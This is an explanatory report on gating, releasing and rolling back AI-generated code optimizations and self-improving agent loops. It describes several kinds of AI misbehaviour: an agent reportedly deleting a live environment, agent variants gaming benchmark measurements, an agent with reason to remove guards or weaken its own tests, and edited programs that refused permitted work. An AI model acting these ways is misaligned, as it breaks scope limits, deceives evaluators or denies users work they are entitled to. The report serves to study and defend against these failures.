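Testing every combination of these settings on a real system would take too long. Isaacs and colleagues start with a mathematical model that takes seconds, then use a simulation that takes minutes, then an imitation of the service that takes hours. They run the real system only on the settings that look dangerous. The faster methods are less accurate. For example, after the surge, the share of requests that were retries was 20% higher in the imitation than in the simulation. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) also examines which queue sizes, request rates and retry rules allow a failure, but covers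 only retry storms.

Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* that looking only for overload is too narrow. They describe the underlying fault as a cycle in which each component's attempt to recover disturbs another. In one incident at a gaming company, such a cycle made the number of active servers repeatedly rise and fall. A recovery test should therefore check that the system both answers requests and settles into a stable state.

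### Limits on retries, and what happens at a limit

Retries multiply when services call one another. If three services in a chain each make up to three attempts, one user request can cause 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 calls to whatever the last service depends on. Letting only one service in the chain retry reduces this to three. Callers can also limit retries to a share of their normal traffic. In the example with 700 requests a second and a capacity of 1,000, a 20% limit keeps the load at or below 840, so the server can recover.

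The timing and order of retries matter too. Farahbakhsh and colleagues modelled a retry storm and found that waiting longer after each failed attempt prevented the failure. Having the server handle original requests before retries also prevented it, and they prefer this approach because it doesn't add the delay.

An engineer who misses the feedback may make it worse. After an outage of Amazon's SimpleDB database in 2014, engineers decided that its storage servers should keep retrying, because giving up had slowed the recovery. Huang and colleagues warn that unlimited retries can put far more load on a struggling system. At Spotify, engineers responded to one incident by recording more detail about failed requests, and the extra work made each retry use more resources in the next incident. An agent asked to prevent an outage from recurring could easily propose either change.

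Every limit also needs a defined response, and a test should trigger it. If a new configuration file is too large, the program can reject it, keep using the last good one and raise an alarm. Since its outage, Cloudflare has been working to check its own configuration files as strictly as files from users. If a queue is full, the service should refuse new requests at once, which takes much less work than accepting them and answering too late. The response has to suit the component. Reusing old data is reasonable for a list of bot features but would be dangerous for a permission check, which should refuse access when it can't get current data.

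### What a scaled-down test cannot show

A full-size copy of a large system is expensive, so teams often test on a smaller one. This can hide the fault they are looking for. Suppose the team tests the cached service with a tenth of its traffic but a full-size database. With the cache empty, 1,000 requests a second reach the database, which can barely serve them. The test passes, but the real system would send 10,000 requests a second and overload the database.

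Reducing the database's capacity to 100 requests a second restores the right proportion, but not everything scales that way. If each of ten servers connects to each of ten others, they need 100 connections. A hundred servers connecting to a hundred others need 10,000, so a test at a tenth of the size has only a hundredth of the connections. Fixed limits don't shrink at all. A test with a tenth of the data would produce a much smaller file, which might never reach a limit of 200 entries. The team can lower the limits in the test to match, but only the ones it knows about.

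Running a change in the real system doesn't test it under full load if traffic is low. Huang and colleagues report that in July 2021, engineers at Microsoft's Azure cloud service released faulty code on the Friday before a long holiday weekend. The fault made background tasks use more processor time, but the release process may have missed the problem because traffic was light. When users returned after the holiday, the service was overwhelmed.

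## Releasing the change, watching it and reversing it

A self-generated change that passes every earlier check can still fail in use, because real traffic contains requests and events that nobody thought to test. A gradual release exposes only a few users to that risk at first. It also lets the team compare the change with the existing code under real conditions and switch back if something goes wrong.

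### Starting with a small share of traffic

In a canary release, the new version handles a small share of real traffic, say 1%, while the current version handles the rest. If the new version does as well as the current one, the team raises its share in steps, such as 10%, 50% and 100%. Both versions should receive randomly chosen requests during the same hours, because traffic at noon differs from traffic at midnight. The new version also starts with empty caches, so it is fairest to compare it with newly started copies of the current version.

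Comparing the two versions can miss damage to anything they share. Suppose a change doubles the number of database queries per request, and the database is running at 60% of its capacity. With 1% of the traffic on the new version, the load rises to 60.6%, too little to notice. At 10% of the traffic, the load is 66%, and at two-thirds, the database is full. Both versions then slow down together, so comparing them still shows little difference. The team can avoid this by measuring the queries per request in the canary and calculating the database load at full traffic.

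A staged release also has to cover every kind of change. Cloudflare released its software in stages but sent configuration changes to data centres in hundreds of cities at once. Such changes led to outages in November and on 5 December 2025, after which Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) announced controlled rollouts for configuration too. An agent's edit to a timeout in a settings file should go through the same stages as an edit to code.

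### What 10,000 clean requests can show

Suppose the canary handles 10,000 requests and violates no constraint. If each request independently has a probability $p$ of a violation, the chance of seeing none in $n$ requests is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit on $p$, given earlier as about $3/n$, is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

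For 10,000 requests, the limit is about 3 in 10,000. At 100 million requests a day, that rate would mean 30,000 violations a day. The true rate may well be zero, but the canary can't show it. To bring the limit down to one violation a day, the team would need 300 million clean requests, which is three days of all the service's traffic or 300 days of a 1% canary.

The formula also assumes that requests are independent. If the 10,000 requests came from 50 users and the fault depends on how an account is set up, the sample size is effectively 50, and about 6% of accounts could still have the fault.

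A canary is much better at finding a slowdown, because a slowdown usually affects most requests. If requests take 50 ms on average with a standard deviation of 20 ms, 10,000 requests on each version are enough to measure the difference in average time to within about 0.55 ms, so an extra 2 ms would stand out.

If one request in a million arrives after an administrator has revoked the user's access partway through a batch, the cached permission check will allow 100 unauthorized actions a day at 100 million requests a day. But 10,000 canary requests have only a 1% chance of including one. Even if they do, the monitors may record nothing unusual, because the new version reports the unauthorized action as a success. The dashboard would show faster responses and slightly fewer refusals, which most people would read as an improvement.

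Waiting for a rare event is therefore a poor test. The team should repeat the deliberate revocation test on the canary, using a test account. Running both versions on each real request, as Amazon did with its authorization engine, also helps when the event occurs. This is harder when requests change something. For example, if both versions charge a card, the customer pays twice, so the new version's payments have to go to a stand-in that charges nobody.

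Watching more measurements produces more false alarms. If a team compares 20 independent measurements and raises an alarm on any difference at the 95% level, a harmless change has a 64% chance of triggering at least one alarm. Requiring stronger evidence for each measurement reduces false alarms but makes real regressions easier to miss. Measurements tied to a global constraint should have more sensitive alarms than the others.

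### Guards that see every request

A runtime guard keeps working after the canary has ended, so it can stop a violation that first becomes possible months later. It can also add little overhead. For example, the permission service could keep a counter that goes up whenever anyone loses access. The cached version would store the counter's value with the permission, read the counter again before each action, and repeat the full check if the value had changed.

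If reading the counter takes 0.1 ms, the batch of 1,000 requests takes 8 + 1,000 × 2.1 = 2,108 ms. That is still 4.7 times as fast as the original 10 s, and the service refuses request 401 if the administrator revokes access after request 400. Each route for removing access still needs its own test to confirm that it raises the counter.

An agent that optimizes for speed has a reason to remove the counter, because it adds 100 ms to each batch. The guard should therefore be in code that the agent can't edit.

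The team also has to decide what a guard does when it detects a violation. For an authorization fault, the guard should refuse the action and raise an alarm. For a wrong result from a faster calculation, it could send the request to the incumbent, if that is still running. A guard that wrongly blocks one request in 100,000 would refuse 1,000 legitimate requests a day in the service above, so it makes sense for a new guard to only record its decisions at first. The guard gives no protection during this trial, so the trial should come before the change goes live.

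### What a rollback cannot restore

Rollback means returning to an earlier version after accepting a change. It stops new harm from the faulty code, but the harm done before then depends on how quickly someone notices the fault. At 30,000 violations a day, a fault that takes four hours to notice and 15 minutes to reverse causes about 5,300 violations. If the new version received only 1% of the traffic, it would cause about 53.

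Returning to the old code doesn't undo the leak of a medical record or cancel an email already sent. GitHub had to log out all its users after its session fault, because removing the faulty code alone would have left some people with other users' cookies. Deleted data comes back only if someone kept a copy. A service can make deletion reversible by hiding a record for 30 days before erasing it, although privacy rules may require faster erasure.

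Reversing a change can also fail if the new version has stored records in a format the old version cannot read. It is safer to first release a version that reads both formats but still writes the old one, and to start writing the new format only when that version is running everywhere. The team can then return to that version and still read every record. Reversing a faulty change on its own may also break later changes that rely on it.

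The team should test a rollback before release. They can install the new version, let it write data, return to the old version and check that the service still works. If a change does something irreversible, a good canary result isn't enough, and the gate should require stronger evidence before release.

### Google's 6,400 automated optimizations

Automated optimization with this kind of supervision already works at a large scale. *ECO* (Lin, Maas and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that searches Google's code for known kinds of waste and uses a language model to write the fixes. The system has changed more than 25,000 lines in over 6,400 commits, the units in which programmers submit code. Fewer than 0.5% of those commits had to be rolled back.

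ECO uses measurements from Google's data centres to find functions that use a lot of processor time. It compares them with past examples of slow code and generates an edit. Google then runs every test the edit might affect, the model reviews its own work against a checklist, and an engineer responsible for the code decides whether to accept it. After release, monitoring tools look for slowdowns and can trigger a rollback.

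The 99.5% figure includes only commits that passed all those checks. The table below shows outcomes for three common kinds of edit, as percentages of proposals.

| Kind of edit | Proposals | Rejected by automated checks | Rejected by reviewers | Went live | Later rolled back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding unnecessary copies of data | 4,959 | 16.1 | 35.8 | 46.7 | 0.16 |
| Removing repeated lookups | 1,421 | 37.4 | 46.6 | 15.5 | 0.14 |
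| Reserving memory for lists in advance | 4,035 | 20.1 | 22.9 | 57.0 | 0.12 |

Fewer than half of the 10,415 proposals went live, and Google later reversed about 15 of those. Reviewers rejected roughly 40% of the proposals that passed the automated checks. They rejected some for changing behaviour in rare cases, and others for style or because they saw no gain.

A commit counts as a success if nobody reversed it, so one that broke a rare security constraint without anyone noticing would count too. The edits were small, about four lines per commit, and followed patterns that Google's engineers had used before. ECO is good evidence that a company can release many small, familiar optimizations with few visible failures, but much weaker evidence that an agent can safely redesign a cache or a login system.

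Lin and colleagues put the savings at several hundred thousand normalized cores, each equal to the computing power of one processor core on a reference machine. Their separate figures for the three kinds of edit add up to more than a million, so the total is uncertain but large either way. They estimate that generating 10,000 commits costs about $3,000 in model fees, excluding reviewers' time.

### The outages of November 2026

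On 12 November 2026, Outlook and other Microsoft 365 services failed around the world. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) traces the failure to a hidden Windows defect in the gateway servers that direct traffic to its email service. A fix that Microsoft began releasing in July had introduced the defect. According to a company executive quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage*, the fix went through the normal staged release over several weeks and then ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. Load tests missed the defect because it was worse on machines with many processor cores, and the tests mostly used less powerful machines.

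Three ordinary conditions then coincided. About 14% of the gateway's capacity was out of service, traffic from Teams had moved to the same servers, and North American use was at its daily peak. As servers stopped responding, the system sent their traffic to the others, which failed in turn. Business Standard's *Over 80% of servers were down at peak of global outage* reports that waiting traffic immediately overwhelmed servers when they returned to service. This resembles the self-sustaining overloads described earlier.

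Microsoft's usual methods could not quickly reverse a change that was several months old, so engineers wrote an update that restored the earlier code. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* reports that each server needed two restarts. Microsoft didn't declare the incident resolved until 14 November. The company has not found any business messages that were lost for good, and it says that neither an attacker nor an AI tool caused the failure. Even a careful canary release could have missed this fault, because the conditions that exposed it didn't arise until November. Repeating the overload test on each type of server might have found it in July.

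On 13 November, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures nationwide for nearly five hours. A newly installed router in Arkansas had flooded an old communications network with connection attempts, which made radar and radio links unreliable at 17 of 22 regional control centres. MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that the contractor stabilized the network by blocking the Arkansas site and another in Texas.

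The cause of the flood is less settled. On 30 November the contractor, L3Harris (2026), said it had identified the cause together with its suppliers and the FAA. *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) reports the company's explanation that two types of router were incompatible and that a recent switch from copper wire to fibre made the problem worse. This is plausible, but L3Harris has an interest in who is blamed. Two weeks earlier, the owner of the router's manufacturer had said the device was working as intended. The head of the FAA said on 14 November that there was no evidence that AI was the cause.

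WPXI's *FAA leader to face Congress* reports that officials also said the same devices had been installed at least 68 times before without problems. By the formula for canaries, 68 trouble-free installations are still compatible with a failure rate of about one in 23.

Apple, JPMorgan Chase and other organisations also had outages that month, according to *Wave of global tech outages fuels online cyber-attack conspiracy fears* (2026). In The Business Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say*, security specialists suggest that a common factor is companies rushing out fixes, often without full testing, because AI tools now find security flaws so quickly. Microsoft alone fixed more than 1,200 flaws in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. The same article says the causes were still unclear, and the US director of national intelligence saw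 no sign the outages were related.

The patching theory doesn't fit Microsoft's account, in which the faulty change dated from July and was released slowly. The theory could still be true of the banks. The Cato Institute, a think tank that opposes heavy regulation of AI, states it as fact for the banks and the National Security Agency, but its article cites no incident reports. So far these outages provide no good evidence that AI-written code was at fault.

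### Two disputed accounts at Amazon

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that engineers at Amazon's cloud business had let Kiro, the company's AI coding agent, make changes to a live system in December 2025. According to the newspaper's sources, the agent decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working in, which caused a 13-hour interruption. Amazon blamed human error, saying that someone had set the access permissions wrongly and that any other tool could have caused the same problem. It also said the incident affected one cost-reporting service in part of China.

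Both accounts could be true, because an agent can choose a destructive action and overly broad permissions can allow it. In either case, denying the agent permission to delete live systems would have prevented the damage.

The second dispute followed outages of Amazon's shopping site in March 2026. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) sets out both sides. The Financial Times had seen a briefing note for a mandatory meeting. The note described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning they affected a lot at once, and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. An Amazon executive also reportedly wrote that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes.

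Amazon replied that this was a regular weekly meeting, that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that none involved AI-written code. It also denied that such an approval rule existed. The statements about AI are partly compatible, because an engineer can cause an outage by following an AI tool's bad advice without using any code it wrote. The accounts of the approval rule conflict. Outsiders would need the incident records to judge how much AI contributed.

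### What a senior engineer's approval is worth

Whether or not Amazon adopted the rule, it is appealing because an experienced engineer may know things that no test covers, such as another team's plan to add a button that immediately revokes access, or a caller that depends on a function being slow. The rejections in ECO suggest that reviewers catch problems that automated checks miss.

Reviewers make mistakes too. One ECO reviewer rejected an edit that reserved space for exactly two items, although a later line of the code confirmed there would always be two. Another replaced a correct edit with their own version. It greatly increased processor use, and Google had to reverse it.

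The larger difficulty is the number of changes. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a software company whose technology chief had told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. They examined 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes submitted for review) from January 2024 to April 2026. Compared with early 2025, monthly pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer handled about twice as many requests. The typical request also grew, from 35 lines to 61.

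The share of requests that people reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Most of the extra human reviews were approvals without a comment.

Yet the company's quality figures barely moved. The share of requests that engineers merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that reversed an earlier change also fell slightly. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that both measures miss undetected defects and code that is hard to maintain. A high merge rate is weak evidence of quality if reviewers have become more lenient. The cached permission check would count as a success on both measures until somebody discovered an unauthorized action.

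Requiring senior approval for every AI-assisted change would add to this load. If each review takes 20 minutes, ten changes a week need a little over three hours. A thousand changes a day need 333 hours, the full working day of about 42 engineers. At that volume, many approvals would probably become a formality. The author's rank is also a poor guide to risk, because a senior engineer can submit the same faulty cache as a junior one.

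An automated check is better when someone can state the requirement exactly and the same fault could recur in many changes. The revocation test takes seconds and works as well on the thousandth change as on the first. Human review is more useful when the requirement isn't written down. A person should also approve any change that deletes data, introduces a new assumption, or alters the tests and guards. If these rules select 20 of the thousand daily changes, one senior engineer can review them in under seven hours.

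## When a system keeps rewriting itself

In each round, a system that keeps rewriting itself edits a program it kept earlier, scores the new version, and keeps or discards it. A fault that passes the acceptance check once can therefore run for many rounds and spread to every version built on the faulty one. Besides judging the newest proposal, whoever is responsible for the check must decide which stored program runs now, what runs if none of them passes, and which one the agent edits next.

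### From a proof of benefit to a benchmark score

In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that may rewrite any part of its own code. It makes a change only after proving mathematically that the change will raise its expected utility, a measure of how well it expects to achieve its goals. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov et al., 2026) points out that a machine with this rule never accepts a harmful change if its proof system is sound, but must miss infinitely many good ones. The proof also depends on a description of the world. If that description leaves out administrators who can revoke access, the machine could accept the cached permission check on the basis of a valid proof.

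Nobody can write such proofs for a large coding agent whose behaviour depends on a language model. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and other researchers introduced in 2025, uses a benchmark score instead. It keeps an archive of coding agents, picks one, has it edit its own code, tests the result on programming tasks and stores the new version if it still works. The language model stays the same while the prompts, tools and other code around it change. Its score on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from open-source Python projects, rose from 20% to 50%. Its developers also reported that some variants raised a score by circumventing the measurement instead of doing the task.

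Even an accurate score shows only how a program did on certain tests at a certain time, and the archive keeps that score after conditions have changed.

### A permission rule that changed after approval

In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens next by building small programs that may act only with permission, whether to return data from a login session, write a file inside an allowed folder, use a tool, or take an action that requires the user's consent. Each test is a sequence of requests mixed with changes, such as revoking a permission. Every operation uses a set number of units. In the consent task, for example, asking the user uses 12 units and acting uses 1.

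The original program is correct and checks permission for every request. A language model then edits it repeatedly. In most experiments, the model is instructed to make the program more efficient without weakening any requirement. A separate log records every action, so a program can't hide an unauthorized one. A program must also complete the permitted work, so one that refuses every request doesn't count as correct.

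In one experiment, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model Qwen3 Coder each produced 24 histories, each a series of successive edits. Every version had to pass the full test suite. After four rounds, the researchers added a new rule to each history. In half the histories, a permission could now depend on another permission further up a chain. Revoking the upper permission cancelled the lower one without changing the lower one's version number, so a cache that compared only that number would keep allowing the action. In the other half, a resource could receive a security classification above the user's clearance, again without changing the version number.

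At that point, 22 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 24 programs performed unauthorized actions under the new rule. Sonnet's programs performed none but tended to refuse work they should have done, and Qwen's remained correct. The original program was correct in all 72 histories because it queried the permission service every time.

In a separate part of the study, where the rules stayed the same, all 792 versions that GPT-5.6 Sol selected were fully correct, so it was not careless in general. Its more efficient programs relied on something that was true under the old rule, and no earlier test could have shown the problem.

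The faults were easy to repair. When the model continued editing the current program and the gate applied the new tests, the main tests detected no unsafe program running in any of the next six rounds. But when the system chose programs from its archive using scores recorded before the change, 22 unsafe programs were still running at the end.

Zhang and colleagues then varied which programs had to pass the new tests: the one to edit, the one to run, both or neither. The table shows the number of unsafe programs at the end of the 72 histories. The independent tests combine events in ways that the main tests don't.

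| Must pass the new tests | Unsafe on main tests | Unsafe on independent tests |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 22 | 23 |
| Only the program to edit | 22 | 23 |
| Only the program to run | 0 | 2 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

Checking only the program the model was going to edit gave it a safe starting point but left the unsafe program in service. Checking the program that was going to run took 23% more test runs than relying on old scores.

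### Correct versions left in the archive

Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with existing search tools. They used OpenEvolve, an open-source program for evolutionary search, and the Darwin Gödel Machine's own functions for choosing programs to edit, computing scores and updating the archive. They introduced the new rule after round 8. GPT-5.6 Sol and Sonnet together produced 48 histories.

In 22 of the 48 histories, selecting by old scores kept an unsafe program through round 100, even though the archive held a correct version. All 22 histories were GPT-5.6 Sol's. In one, the system kept choosing a program from round 3 with a stored score of 0.108, although that program scored 0 under the new tests and the archive also contained correct programs from rounds 9 and 13. When the researchers recalculated the stored scores, the system switched to the round 13 program before making another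 edit.

They recalculated the scores in all 48 archives at round 20 and continued the search to round 60. By then, no programs were unsafe on the main tests, compared with 22 when the search continued with the old scores. On the independent tests, three were unsafe with the recalculation and 25 without it.

One of those three stored a separate decision for each request but a single version number for all of them. After a permission changed, checking request A updated the shared number. The old decision for request B then appeared to be current, so the program acted on it without rechecking. The main tests never arranged requests in that order, so recalculating the score couldn't reveal the fault.

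The researchers also made one part of the problem easier than it usually is by supplying the new rule and its tests together. In practice, a rule may change without anyone telling the gate's owner. The gate should record which version of the rules each score came from, and the team should list the services and permissions the program depends on, so that a change to any of them triggers a new evaluation.

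### What runs when the gate rejects everything

The acceptance rule at the start of this report keeps the incumbent unless a proposal is both better and acceptable. In a repeated loop, that rule has a flaw. Let $A$ be the set of programs, including the incumbent, that pass the current tests. The usual rule is

$$\text{program to run} = \begin{cases} \text{the best program in } A & \text{if } A \text{ is not empty} \\ \text{the incumbent} & \text{if } A \text{ is empty} \end{cases}$$

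If the incumbent and every proposal fail, $A$ is empty and the failed incumbent keeps running.

Zhang and colleagues isolated this case with 42 programs that had already failed. GPT-5.6 Sol and Sonnet each wrote two repairs for every program. Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's repairs failed for six programs, and both of Sonnet's failed for eight. In all 14 cases, keeping the current program left an unsafe program running, while returning to the original program restored safety.

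The flaw can last a long time. In another set of histories, with unchanged rules, the researchers counted 346 rounds in which an unsafe program ran even though the gate applied the full tests. Each time, the gate correctly rejected the incumbent and both proposals, but the incumbent kept running. Qwen3 Coder's histories accounted for 345 of these rounds, so a better editor makes the situation much rarer, but the gate still needs a rule for what to do when it rejects all three programs.

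One option is to return to the original program. Another is to return to an earlier version that passes the current tests, which Zhang and colleagues call validated rollback. In 20 of the 72 histories, the most recent version to have passed the complete old test suite was unsafe after the permission rule changed. A team that keeps a "last known good" version for emergencies should therefore retest it against the current tests before relying on it.

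If no stored program passes, the system can only pause. The researchers tested this in 24 histories by adding a requirement that every stored program failed, including the original. The model produced a passing repair within one round in 23 histories and within two rounds in the other. In that history, the usual rule ran an unsafe program for one round, while the pausing rule ran nothing. A stopped program can't perform an unauthorized action, but these results are very little evidence about how pausing works over longer periods.

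Stopping can be dangerous in other systems, as it was when Ariane 5's guidance unit shut down in flight. A web service can refuse requests until someone repairs it, but a brake controller needs a simple, tested program to fall back on.

### Which version to edit next

Which program a model edits affects how quickly the system recovers. Zhang and colleagues took 42 unsafe programs written by Devstral 2, GLM 4.7 Flash and Qwen3 Coder, and had each model repair its own failures. The model edited either the failed program or the original one, with the same tests and information about the failures. After six rounds, 14 of the 42 cases were still unsafe when the model edited the failed program, compared with one when it edited the original.

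A likely reason is that a failed program already contains the faulty shortcut, and a weaker model may adjust the shortcut without finding what is missing. Starting from the original removes the shortcut. The advantage of doing so varied by model and was largest for Qwen. After GPT-5.6 Sol repaired all 42 programs, none was unsafe under either method. After Sonnet's repairs, one program was unsafe when it edited the failed versions, and none was when it edited the originals.

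A system can run a tested fallback while the model edits whichever version gives the best chance of a repair, even if that is the original.

### How much of the saving was real

The largest part of the study tested whether a safe loop still produces useful optimizations. Devstral, GLM and Qwen produced 288 histories of 12 rounds under each set of rules. The table shows how many histories ended with an unsafe program, how many with a fully correct one, and the average reduction in the computation needed for routine work. In the first two rows, the gate ran only some of its tests in the first three rounds.

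| Rule | Unsafe at the end | Fully correct | Cost saved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the current program | 65 | 193 | 60.9 |
| Edit the original program | 10 | 269 | 47.9 |
| Block unauthorized actions with a guard | 0 | 253 | 47.9 |
| Return to a version that passes current tests | 0 | 288 | 43.5 |
| Run the full tests from the first round | 0 | 288 | 43.4 |

The figure for the highest saving includes programs that saved money by skipping necessary checks. In one consent test, a user allowed a program to publish something and then withdrew consent after the second of four requests. Asking for consent cost 12 units and publishing cost 1. The faulty program asked once and published four times, for 12 + 4 × 1 = 16 units. A repaired version asked every time and published only twice, for 4 × 12 + 2 × 1 = 50 units, so anyone comparing only the costs would prefer the faulty program.

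The guard stopped every unauthorized action, but 35 histories still ended with a program that failed to do some permitted work. The two methods that kept all 288 histories correct each saved more than 43%.

Those figures leave out the resources used for testing. If each new version handles only one batch of routine work before the next replaces it, the tests use more resources than the optimization saves. At 100 batches per version, running the full tests from the start reduced total resource use by about 37% over the whole run, testing included. Testing could therefore cancel out the gains of a system that rewrites itself every few minutes, and editing less often may use fewer resources.

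These results come from small tasks that the researchers designed, with a correct original program, a written list of requirements and reliable tests. Real systems often lack all three. The study measured efficiency in operations, not time or money. The language model doing the editing never changed, so the study doesn't cover a system that also rewrites its own method of improvement. The researchers also tried repeated optimization on simulated airline and retail conversations and found no systematic rise in authorization failures. In the experiment with the new permission rule, they started with a third of the histories and added the rest after seeing the first results. That can bias a study, but the pattern was the same in both batches. Seven of GPT-5.6 Sol's first eight programs were unsafe, as were 15 of the next 16.

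### Why no gate accepts exactly the improvements

Better tests would catch more of these faults, but Moser and colleagues prove that no automatic gate can be perfect for every possible program. They assume that the gate always finishes and gives an answer. Their true score $J(p)$ is deliberately simple. It is 1 if program $p$, given the input 0, eventually stops and outputs 1, and it is 0 otherwise. A gate $V(p,q)$ returns 1 if it accepts $q$ as a replacement for $p$. A perfect gate would satisfy

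$$V(p,q) = 1 \quad \text{exactly when} \quad J(q) > J(p)$$

Let $p$ be a program that outputs 0, so $J(p) = 0$. Now consider this candidate $q$:

```
if gate(p, q) == 1:
    output 0
else:
    output 1
```

The candidate $q$ passes its own code to the gate. If the gate accepts $q$, then $q$ outputs 0 and is no improvement. If the gate rejects $q$, then $q$ outputs 1 and is a real improvement, so the gate is wrong either way. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that such a program exists.

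This is an extreme version of a familiar problem, where an agent learns what its evaluator accepts and writes code to suit it. Hiding the gate's code would make $q$ harder to write, but $q$ would still exist. Adding randomness doesn't help either. Moser and colleagues show that even a randomized gate can't keep its error rate to one third or less on every pair of programs, because an ordinary program could check all of the gate's random choices and turn it into a perfect gate.

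The result is close to Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Under this theorem, no program can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. For a fixed $p$, "better than $p$" is such a property, so Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this part of their result is nearly a restatement. Their proof adds a specific candidate on which the gate fails. They also prove that no tool that searches a list of proposals can always find even one improvement when the list contains one.

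### A measured score that rises while the true score falls

A time limit removes the contradiction. Suppose the gate is given a fixed number of proposals, runs each program for at most $T$ steps, and counts anything slower as a failure. It can then try every proposal and pick one that improves the time-limited score, if one exists. The candidate $q$ no longer produces a contradiction, because it has to run the gate, which takes more than $T$ steps, so $q$ times out.

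But the guarantee now covers only the time-limited score. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which that score rises every round while the true score falls. In an example with six tasks, the true score is the number a program eventually answers correctly, and the time-limited score counts only the correct answers that arrive within the time limit.

| Version | Fast and correct | Slow and correct | Wrong | Measured score | True score |
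|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| After update 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| After update 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After update 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each update makes one slow answer fast and breaks another slow answer. The gate accepts all three without any deception by the programs. Checking each task for regressions at the same time limit wouldn't help, because each broken answer already counted as a failure before the update.

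Whether the loss matters depends on the use. A late answer from a brake controller is worthless, so the measured score would be the right one. For an overnight report, a slow correct answer is much better than a fast wrong one. The same pattern can arise with anything else the evaluation leaves out.

Moser and colleagues suggest repeating the evaluation from time to time with a larger time limit. It helps to include the original program, because each version loses only one answer compared with its predecessor, which might be mistaken for noise on a larger benchmark, but the last version has lost half of the original's correct answers. The example is a mathematical construction, so it shows that this kind of drift is possible, but not how often it happens. The experiments in which GPT-4o repeatedly edited secure programs and introduced vulnerabilities are better evidence that drift occurs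 in practice.

### A sound gate that rejects some good changes

The theorem rules out a gate that accepts every improvement and nothing else. It allows a gate that never accepts a bad change but rejects some good ones. A gate that rejects everything qualifies but is useless. A more practical gate accepts a change only if the agent supplies a proof that a fixed program can check. A sound gate rejects the candidate $q$, so the system misses a real improvement but accepts nothing harmful.

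It is usually worth rejecting some safe self-generated optimizations to keep out faulty ones. The service stays as fast as it was if the gate rejects a useful speedup, but strangers may read private records if it accepts a faulty permission cache. The gate can reject every change that stores a permission unless the new code also checks for revocations before each action. This rule would also block some harmless caches, so the service would miss some speedups.

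A sound gate guarantees only the property it checks, so Amazon's engineers still compared their formally verified authorization engine with the old one. A person can help with the cases an automatic gate can't settle. Moser and colleagues note that the theorem doesn't apply to human judgment, but that doesn't mean human judgment is reliable.

### Keeping the evaluator out of reach

An agent that can edit its own tests can pass them by weakening them. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) proposes to make such an edit impossible to express. It describes an agent system called Antahkarana that can propose changes to its own policy, such as the risk level at which it alerts a person. The format for proposals has terms for policy rules but none for the tests, the limits or the program that judges proposals. A change that makes the policy stricter can take effect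 automatically if it passes the tests, but one that makes it looser needs a person's approval. In a demonstration, the system lowered its alert threshold from 0.80 to 0.59, so it would alert people more often.

Each proposal must also include a prediction of its effect on recorded data, and the system rejects the proposal if the prediction is wrong. This check takes little work and catches changes whose consequences the agent has misjudged. However, a system that can tighten its policy on its own but not loosen it may gradually refuse more legitimate work, which is another reason to test permitted actions.

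Soni also uses standing release invariants, which are requirements that every later version must preserve. The most important is that no action happens without a matching, unexpired permission token. Developers write the tests for a new feature before the feature itself, and every release must also pass all the earlier tests. Over the project, the test suite grew from 122 tests to 563.

To check the invariants, Soni built simplified models of the system and had a program examine every state each model could reach, up to 291 states. The program also had to find the fault in deliberately broken models. In one, an action could bypass the permission check, and the program found a four-step sequence that did so. Testing any gate this way is useful, because a checker that approves everything looks correct until someone gives it a known fault.

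The permission invariants held without changes through six further releases. In a separate run on real hardware with the gate in place, a small model's accuracy on held-out questions rose from 20% to 70%. The gate rejected one proposal that only made the model more confident and another that made it less accurate. But Soni, the sole author, graded his own system and ran the hardware test only once. The exhaustive checks cover simplified models of the code, so they could miss a fault where the running code differs from those models.

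### A floor that does not move

A gate that tolerates a small loss in each round can allow a large one over time. If every version may do up to three percentage points worse than its predecessor, ten accepted changes could lose 30 points. PRECEPT, the system Guo and colleagues built to stop agents from repeating security mistakes, prevents this by comparing each version with the unmodified agent. If $P_0$ is the share of tasks for which the unmodified agent writes working code, every later version $t$ must satisfy

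$$P_t \ge P_0 - 3 \text{ percentage points}$$

The system is allowed to lose at most three points in total, however many changes it accepts. Measurements vary between runs, so in practice the gate rejects a version only when the evidence clearly shows it is below the floor.

PRECEPT revises a library of written security principles that the agent reads before each task, but doesn't edit the agent's code. It keeps a revision only if new test runs meet a set of statistical conditions. A language model can veto a revision that meets those conditions, but it can't approve one that fails them.

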